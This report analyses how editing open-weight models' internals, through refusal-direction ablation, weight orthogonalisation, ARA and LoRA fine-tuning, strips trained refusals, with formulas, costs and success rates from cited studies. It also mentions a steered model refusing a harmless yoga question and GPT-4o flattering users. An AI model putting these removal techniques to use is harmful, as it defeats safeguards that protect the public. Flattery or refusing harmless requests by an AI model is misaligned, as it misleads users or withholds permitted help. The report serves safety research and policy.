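# Whether editing a model's internals helps attackers or defenders of open-weight AI

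## Open-weight models, their safeguards and what access to the weights allows

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so whoever has them has a working copy of the model. Users of a closed model send text to a company's servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, lists seven levels of access between a model that nobody outside the company can use and an unrestricted release of weights, code and training data. Most "open source" models are in the middle of that range because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code.

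Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index, a ranking of general capability, and open models held the next four. Estimates of the delay depend on the measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at 3 to 12 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, as cited in Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

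Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets white-box access, meaning they can read and change the weights and internal activity as well as the inputs and outputs. Some people use this access to remove a model's trained refusals. Developers, hosting companies and researchers use it to harden, test and monitor models. Interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour, provides tools for both. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends a good deal on where in the system a safeguard sits and the order in which the two sides act.

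### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It picks one, appends it and repeats. To do this it first looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. In simplified form, each layer performs

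x → x + f(x)

where x is the vector for one token and f is the layer's own calculation, which also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The running vector x is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into the probabilities for the next token.

The weights are the numbers inside f that are set by training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, so activations differ with every input.

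Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream remains there for later layers, unless one of them cancels it. Researchers have found that many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of the residual stream's vectors. Someone who holds the weights, unlike a customer of a closed model's API, can stop the calculation at any layer, measure how far the vector points along a chosen direction, and increase or decrease that component. Directional ablation, which removes the component entirely, is the version that matters most for refusals.

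### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Given a question about making a weapon, it continues with whatever text would plausibly follow.

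The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on new examples. Some of these are conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. Usually, people or another model then score alternative replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply scores well if it declines a dangerous request and badly if it declines a harmless one. Refusal is a tendency produced by many small changes to the same weights the model uses for everything else, rather than a written rule or a list of banned topics.

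*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training, which comes later, therefore mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. A person who wants a harmful answer from a capable open-weight model may only need to undo that training, without teaching the model anything new.

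### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are separate programs that run around the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can have a classifier check each prompt and reply, and it can suspend accounts that keep making prohibited requests. Developers of open-weight models publish such classifiers too. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each released one as a companion to their models. Someone who downloads a model can simply not run the classifier, which takes no skill. They can also leave out a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations for signs of, say, harmful intent, because it too is a separate program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds such add-ons useful because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and give businesses safeguards to build into their products.

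Refusals trained into a model's weights are included in every copy and work by default. A downloader can disable them, but only by tampering, that is, by changing the weights or activations. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples and directional ablation both work. Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, developers can at most make trained safeguards harder to remove, and "tamper resistance" refers to that difficulty.

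Developers can also filter texts about dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, rank this among the most durable defences available, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never had. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, either by training the model on it or by giving the model documents that contain it. Filtering is weak against the second method. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew nothing of biological threats but still answered questions about them when given a text containing the answers. They read the evidence as showing that filtering lasts when it covers a whole scientific domain, but not when it targets a simple tendency such as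 toxicity. They leave the question open for skills like hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

Unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, falls between refusal training and data filtering. Tse and colleagues report that existing methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that light fine-tuning or an edit to the activations brings it back. For now, someone who downloads the model can treat unlearning as one more trained-in safeguard to remove.

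Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, one per organisation. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages concerned later training stages rather than pretraining. One, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, included tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, and practice has changed since. In August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Still, the public record gives little reason to think that most of the models people had downloaded by late 2025 had safeguards stronger than ordinary refusal training.

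### Attackers, defenders and the order of moves

Here, "attackers" means people who want harmful help from a model. Many people remove refusals for other reasons, such as curiosity, writing fiction or irritation at a model that refuses too often. They don't count as attackers, though attackers can use what they publish.

Defenders have different powers depending on their role. Before release, the developer controls nearly everything, including the training data, the training, the tests and whether to publish the model. After release, companies that host the model can filter and monitor their own users' activity, and model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face can take down copies that break their rules. Outside researchers can find flaws and develop defences at any stage, but they cannot make anyone adopt those defences.

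The developer of an open-weight model must choose its safeguards before release and cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues show how this differs from a hosted model by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but only people who chose to install it would have received the fix. Open-weight developers accept that they cannot undo a release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports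 that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

The attacker adapts after the model is released and can practise on the finished model unobserved. Casper and colleagues stress the loss of monitoring as much as the loss of control. Nobody can monitor use centrally, models pass through many hands and jurisdictions before reaching a user, and researchers struggle even to trace where a model has spread. The attacker also benefits from later research, since a model released this year has to withstand techniques that someone will publish next year.

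Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, others can use the result. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks, up to well-resourced actors with skills and computers comparable to a developer's. They observe that the tiers matter less than the sharing between them, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to run. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. Other users had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed formats that run on ordinary hardware. One prolific repackager's account later disappeared from the platform, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain available elsewhere. The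 counts are rough because an AI classifier sorted the models and no human checked the results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes takedowns as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but says a motivated person can still find a copy that someone rehosted or kept.

So a safeguard in the weights has to hold against the most capable person willing to publish the result, which is much harder than holding against the typical user. The problem is somewhat smaller for the largest models, because they need serious computing power to modify and even to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The 10a Labs figures are consistent with this, in that 41% of the repositories it found held models of three to eight billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop. But small models dominate that count, so it provides little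 evidence about how readily people modify and share the very largest.

A developer can learn from attacks on one model before training the next, and a better and safer successor may draw users away from the old version. But the old version remains available, and an attacker who finds it capable enough doesn't have to overcome the new defences.

### What it means to favour one side

Security writers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. The term describes the overall situation fairly well, but it is imprecise for judging a particular technique. We can check a claim that a piece of interpretability research favours attackers or defenders by applying three tests, which are the same for every method on either side.

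Tampering with a model takes computing time, data and skill, and can damage the model's general ability. Defending a model takes extra training and often makes it less useful. Casper and colleagues note that models with defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. They also estimate that an attacker might run thousands of steps of fine-tuning in minutes, for tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands that many steps may still offer little protection. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes how removing a model's guardrails, which once took time and deep expertise, became much easier within a few months. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly stripped models per month before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards.

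Whether editing a model's internals helps attackers or defenders also depends on what each could do without interpretability. An attacker can fine-tune a model without understanding its internals. If fine-tuning already produces the same compliant model with similar effort, editing the activations adds little. Policy analysts apply this logic to whole releases when they assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The same comparison applies to defenders, who can filter training data and screen prompts with an ordinary text classifier without looking inside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as unclear how far new interpretability techniques compete with such simple baselines.

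The remaining test is whether the attacker or the defender can respond last. A defence that looks sound at release is less useful if attackers can study it for as long as they like and its author cannot respond. The answer can differ for the same model. A company that hosts an open-weight model behind its own interface has white-box access and can also respond last, because it can change its monitor the same day users find a way around it. It cannot respond to someone who has downloaded the same weights to a private machine.

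## How a refusal direction is found and removed

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing, without any further training. The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 interpretability paper in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. They found that removing one direction from the residual stream was enough to stop most refusals. The paper is no longer a good guide to the tools in use, since some newer ones don't look for a direction at all. This affects how much attackers still depend on interpretability.

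### The difference between two averages

The method starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on each request and records the activation at one layer, at a token just after the end of the request, where the model is about to begin its reply. Averaging over the harmful requests gives a vector μ, and averaging over the harmless ones gives a vector ν. The candidate refusal direction is the difference between them:

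r = μ − ν

Averaging cancels most differences between individual requests, such as topic or length, and keeps what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1.

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. For each model, Arditi and colleagues picked the candidate that worked best on a separate set of requests. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the rest of the model's behaviour had to change as little as possible.

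Directional ablation then replaces every activation x, at every layer and every token, with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It measures how far x points along r̂. Subtracting that amount of r̂ from x leaves a vector at right angles to r̂. Mathematicians call this projection onto the space orthogonal to r̂.

For example, suppose each activation has only two entries, and the average activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation (2, 4), its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52) from the activation leaves (−0.64, 0.48), whose component along r̂ is zero.

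The same step moves both averages, (4, 5) and (1, 1), to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), so later layers can no longer distinguish the average harmful request from the average harmless one. Ablation also removes the harmless average's component of 1.4 along r̂, which changes how the model represents harmless requests and can cause side effects. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes several later variants that try to limit this kind of damage, for instance by first removing from r̂ its component along the harmless average.

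### Writing the change into the weights

This form of ablation has to run every time the model does, but Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights has exactly the same effect.

Apart from the token vectors it starts with, everything in the residual stream is something that a layer added. What a layer adds is a product Wz, where W is a matrix of weights and z is the layer's intermediate result. Such a product is always a weighted sum of the columns of W. If every column is at right angles to r̂, then so is the sum, whatever z happens to be. The edit therefore applies the projection to the columns:

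W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

A column that held (2, 4) in the example would now hold (−0.64, 0.48). Once the editor has changed the token vectors and the remaining parameters that feed the stream in the same way, no part of the model can write along r̂, so nothing needs to be removed while it runs. The result is an ordinary model file that runs in ordinary software at the usual speed.

The equivalence depends on the architecture. Recent models in the Gemma and OLMo families rescale each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and Young points out that this puts part of the removed direction back.

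### Tests on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To check whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they gave each model 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. The researchers measured both refusal rates and the safety of the answers because a model can avoid stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and still say nothing harmful.

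To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, they added r to the activations at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models then refused these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They then compared the weight edit with other attacks on a benchmark of 159 harmful requests. The edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84% of them, up from 7 to 10%. The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. With the default system prompt, the attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.4% for the 70-billion one. Without it, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. The higher figures are the relevant ones for open weights, because anyone who runs the model on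 their own computer can leave the system prompt out.

The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may partly reflect lost caution rather than lost knowledge.

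A smaller experiment suggests that the model uses this direction when it refuses, and that the edit does not just break the model. Attackers without access to the weights can sometimes get past a refusal by adding a seemingly meaningless string of text to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The experiment covered only one adversarial string and one model.

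The method needs neither gradient-based training nor examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. They argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning and the method made this only marginally easier. That seems right for someone able to fine-tune. The argument is weaker for people without the data or experience to do so, since the method gave them a simpler way to get much the same result.

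The researchers called their work an existence proof and did not claim to have found the best way to extract the direction. They also left open whether it represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### One direction or several

An experiment can show that one direction controls refusal without ruling out others. For example, a model might refuse whenever an activation's components along two directions, a and b, add up to at least 5. A harmful request gives a = 4 and b = 3. Removing either component brings the total below 5, so each direction is necessary for the refusal. Adding enough of either to a harmless request causes a refusal, so each is also sufficient. In a second model with the same rule, the harmful request gives a = 4 and b = 6, and the model still refuses after a is removed because b alone is above 5. Much of the dispute over the geometry of refusal is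 about which of these two cases real models resemble.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by starting with a random vector and adjusting it in small steps until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse. Removing these directions had fewer side effects than removing those found by subtracting averages, with a drop in TruthfulQA score that was 40% smaller on average.

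The same search also found families of directions called concept cones. A concept cone contains every combination of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. With two basis directions b₁ and b₂, it contains every vector λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or more and not both zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had little effect on refusal.

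A cone's basis directions might still reflect a single mechanism. Being at right angles to one another does not make them independent, because the model's layers are nonlinear. When the researchers ablated one direction, a second direction at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more gave a higher rate than removing the original single direction. This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism, at least in that model. The researchers caution that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers,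 which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal directions need not be at right angles to each other. They treated refusal as a curved region of activation space and described it with several closely related, overlapping directions. To find these, they grouped the activations from harmful requests into local clusters and subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the centre of each. Removing two to seven of these directions worked better than removing a single direction on all eight models tested. The attack success rate was 88% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 15% for a single direction, and 59% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0%.

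These margins partly reflect search effort. Piras and colleagues chose each combination by testing hundreds of options with a harmfulness judge, while the single-direction baseline had no comparable search. In Gemma 2 9B, the single direction calculated as a difference between averages reached 39% and several directions reached 96%, but one direction found by the method of Wollschläger and colleagues reached 92%. Most of the gain in that model therefore came from finding a better direction rather than removing more of them. In Llama 3 8B, however, the better single direction reached only 32%, so removing several directions does seem to help there.

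In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues sorted refusals into 11 categories, some about safety and others about requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. They found a separate direction for each category, and directions for similar categories were closer together. Yet steering a model along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of refusal features that all the categories share, and say the features specific to each category mostly affect the style of the refusal. In their ablation tests, several components of refusal still remained. So one direction may be enough to make a model refuse more or less often, but removing refusals completely takes more than one.

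There is also evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction a few tokens later, at the end of the text that closes the user's turn. The two directions had separable effects. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests may mix the two signals, which would help explain why Arditi and colleagues could not say what their direction meant.

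For someone trying to remove a model's refusals, the geometry matters only if the model still refuses some requests after one direction is removed. The number of remaining refusals ranges from few to a great many depending on the model, and nobody can yet predict it from a general theory of refusal.

### Edits that need no estimated direction

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which an open-source developer released in 2026, avoids this uncertainty by making no assumption about how a model represents refusal. For each weight matrix it targets, it uses optimisation to search for a limited change that makes the matrix's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs as they were. If the matrices it edits carry the refusal, ARA can in principle remove it whether it lies along one direction, in a cone or in a less regular structure.

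Direction-based tools have also moved towards automated search. The ones Young tested still estimate directions, but a search selects which to use, where to apply the edit and how strongly. It tries many settings, counts the refusals that remain, and measures how much the model's behaviour has changed on harmless requests.

Attackers therefore depend on interpretability less than they did in 2024. ARA still needs white-box access, and it grew out of research that began with the refusal direction. But like fine-tuning, it works by optimising towards a result, so its user does not have to know what any activation represents, and a new discovery about the geometry of refusal would not obviously improve it. A safeguard designed to hide or scramble the refusal direction may do little against ARA, because the method does not look for that direction.

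### Whether newer models resist removal

ARA's developer reported that direction-based editing worked easily on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If so, ordinary progress in safety training would already be making refusals harder to remove. Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later release from the same family. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair were smaller Qwen models.

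Young edited every model with three direction-based methods (four on the small pair) and with ARA, using the same requests, the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change behaviour on harmless requests. He then gave each edited model 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, and an automatic judge labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows how the refusal rate changed from the older to the newer model. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

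| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

*Changes in percentage points.*

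Across the pairs, the change in remaining refusals ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based removal and from −26 to +34 points for ARA, with no general trend towards resistance. The average increase for direction-based removal over the four larger pairs was 12.8 points, but the 95% interval was −13.9 to +39.5.

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but direction-based editing left far more refusals in the newer one, while ARA did not. One possible cause, which Young did not test, is more varied wording in the refusals used for training. In another study he cites, such variety made a small OLMo 2 model harder to edit. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the claim, because ARA left 6% of refusals in the older model and 40% in the newer one.

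Testing a model with only one method can be misleading, as results for Gemma 4 31B show. The simplest direction-based edit failed, and the model still refused 90% of the prompts. An auditor who stopped there would have called the model highly resistant, but ARA reduced refusals to 0.6%.

The comparison's largest weakness is that the search is partly random and Young ran it only once for each method on each of the larger models. When he repeated it on the small pair, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14-point increase for ARA in that pair disappeared. Only the direction-based increase in the OLMo pair stood out under both of two ways of allowing for this variation. The contrasts between ARA and the direction-based methods are preliminary because each uses a single ARA run per model.

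The results also depended on the prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 himself, all requests for malicious code. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's on those prompts, but 7 points lower on the public ones. No human checked the automatic judge's labels, and each model gave one reply per prompt with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The releases within a pair differ in size and architecture as well as in safety training, so the study does not show why one was harder to edit than another.

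Some other edits have also lowered refusal rates further than Young's did. He compared his edited models with eight stripped versions that other people had already published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, where his best edit left 14.0%. One version of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, where his best left 10.8%. Both kept their average scores on ability tests to within a point of the original. The newer OLMo model had shown the clearest sign of resistance in the study, but a different method or more effort removed most of the refusals that Young's best edit had left. Young's own searches were fairly quick. On one of the bigger models, a search took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor for a direction-based method, and 81 minutes for ARA.

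### Damage to other abilities

The edit is also less useful to an attacker if it makes the model worse. Arditi and colleagues found that it did almost no damage, and this has held up in most later tests, with some conspicuous exceptions.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, December 2025) compared four removal tools on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Young could compare ability before and after the edit for three of the tools on three of the models. Scores fell most on school mathematics. A tool that searches automatically for the best edit lowered them by an average of 7.8 points, while two simpler, single-pass tools lowered them by 0.1 and 0.3. One model accounts for most of the 7.8-point average. Yi-1.5-9B fell 18.8 points under the automated tool, from 70.9% to 52.1%. It gained 1.5 points under one of the simpler tools, but that gain is roughly the size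 of the measurement error.

The study reported remaining refusals only for the automated tool, so the simpler tools' gentler edits may have removed less of the refusal behavior. Each result also came from one run with default settings, so the study doesn't establish that the simpler tools are better. The large loss does show that refusal and mathematical reasoning can be hard to separate in some models, or at least that a careless edit can affect both.

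Young's 2026 comparison measured five abilities, including coding and following instructions. Across the 42 models in the main analysis, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Losses were larger when he corrected one direction-based method for the rescaling in Gemma and OLMo models. The correction removed more refusals from all four models he tried it on, but it lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores by an average of 21 points. A loss that large would put off many users, though ARA had already removed nearly all of the model's refusals without one.

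### Compliance and competence

A model that has stopped refusing may still be of no use to an attacker. Refusal rates measure how often a model declines, and attack success rates usually depend on a judge's opinion of the reply, so neither establishes that the instructions would work. In the four larger model pairs that Young studied, a classifier rated only about 75% of the edited models' non-refusing replies as harmful.

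In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on 10 requests for misuse. Removing a single refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, or from about 3 replies in 30 to 14. The average score on the security tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.50. In an earlier trial with fewer prompts, the same kind of edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models.

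The unedited models refused only 17% of the security tasks. Removing the refusal direction lowered that to 11%, but so did removing a random direction, which gave a score of 0.47. Most of the failures therefore came from a lack of skill, which ablation cannot fix. Fine-tuning on examples of similar tasks raised the score to 0.87.

This small study tested small models on ten misuse requests and scored the responses by fixed rules. It supports the narrow conclusion that a large rise in compliance can come with almost no rise in ability. It does not show that abliteration is harmless in a more capable model, where refusal may be the main barrier to a competent answer. Young cites a study of code-writing models that is consistent with this interpretation. After abliteration, the models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

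## What fine-tuning removes and adds, and how developers test for it

People were fine-tuning models to remove refusals before anyone had published a refusal direction. Unlike ablation, fine-tuning can also give a model skills it lacked. Some developers now fine-tune their own models in the same way before release to find out what an attacker could make them do.

### A handful of examples

To fine-tune a chat model, the user supplies requests together with the answers the model should give. The training software looks up the probability p that the model currently assigns to each token of an answer and calculates a loss:

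L = −log p

A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. The software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss, then takes a gradient step, which moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The researchers also trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

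| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

*Share of harmful replies before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures vary because the system prompts differed.*

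The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama 2. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

The harmless data did less damage, but a business that adapts a model for schoolchildren, for example, could weaken its safeguards without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The new training may overwrite some of the old, and training a model to be as helpful as possible may work against its tendency to refuse. A company that offers fine-tuning cannot protect its model just by rejecting harmful training data. The researchers also showed that training on specially designed examples can remove most refusals, even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

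When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into 100 harmful training examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that were harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require this mixture, but someone who trains a downloaded copy on their own machine can leave the refusals out.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory when there are 70 billion of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, it now computes

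h = Wx + BAx

The matrix A has few rows and B has few columns, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If A has four rows and B has four columns, together they hold 8,000, or 0.8% as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. After training, the user can merge the addition into W or keep it as a separate file, called an adapter.

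Like LoRA, abliteration adds a matrix product BA to the weights W. In its edit, W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W, B is the single column −r̂ and A is the single row r̂ᵀW. LoRA instead finds the values in B and A by training on example answers.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, combined adapters with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. They could then train the 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the modified one refused 5. The model's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 62% to 63%, so the training did no visible damage. The training also reduced refusals of requests involving copyright, which the training examples did not cover.

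A year later the price was much lower. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes for less than $0.50. Newer training methods were three to five times faster still. According to the paper, the same job took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The finished adapter was smaller than 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the model could add it immediately.

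Removing refusals from larger and more recent models costs more, but not enough to stop a serious attacker. The news summary *Automated draft from LLL* describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with abilities similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours fine-tuning the model, which reduced its refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core capabilities.

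### Why so few steps are enough

Safety training may be easy to undo because it changes so little. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had pretraining but no safety training.

The chat models' refusals were highly uniform. Llama began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the base models start their answers with a phrase of this kind and let them continue. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This works because a base model produces a plausible continuation of the text it is given, and text that starts with a refusal seldom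 goes on to give harmful instructions. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

To check whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers measured how far the chat and base models' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

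D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, where p(v) is the chat model's probability for that token and q(v) is the base model's. If the two probabilities are equal for every token, D is zero.

Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the chat model gives 0.98 and 0.02, so the divergence is about 1.48. If the base model's probabilities at some later position are 0.55 and 0.45 and the chat model's are 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence there is about 0.005. The measurements on both real models also showed a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

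Standard training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When training scores the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

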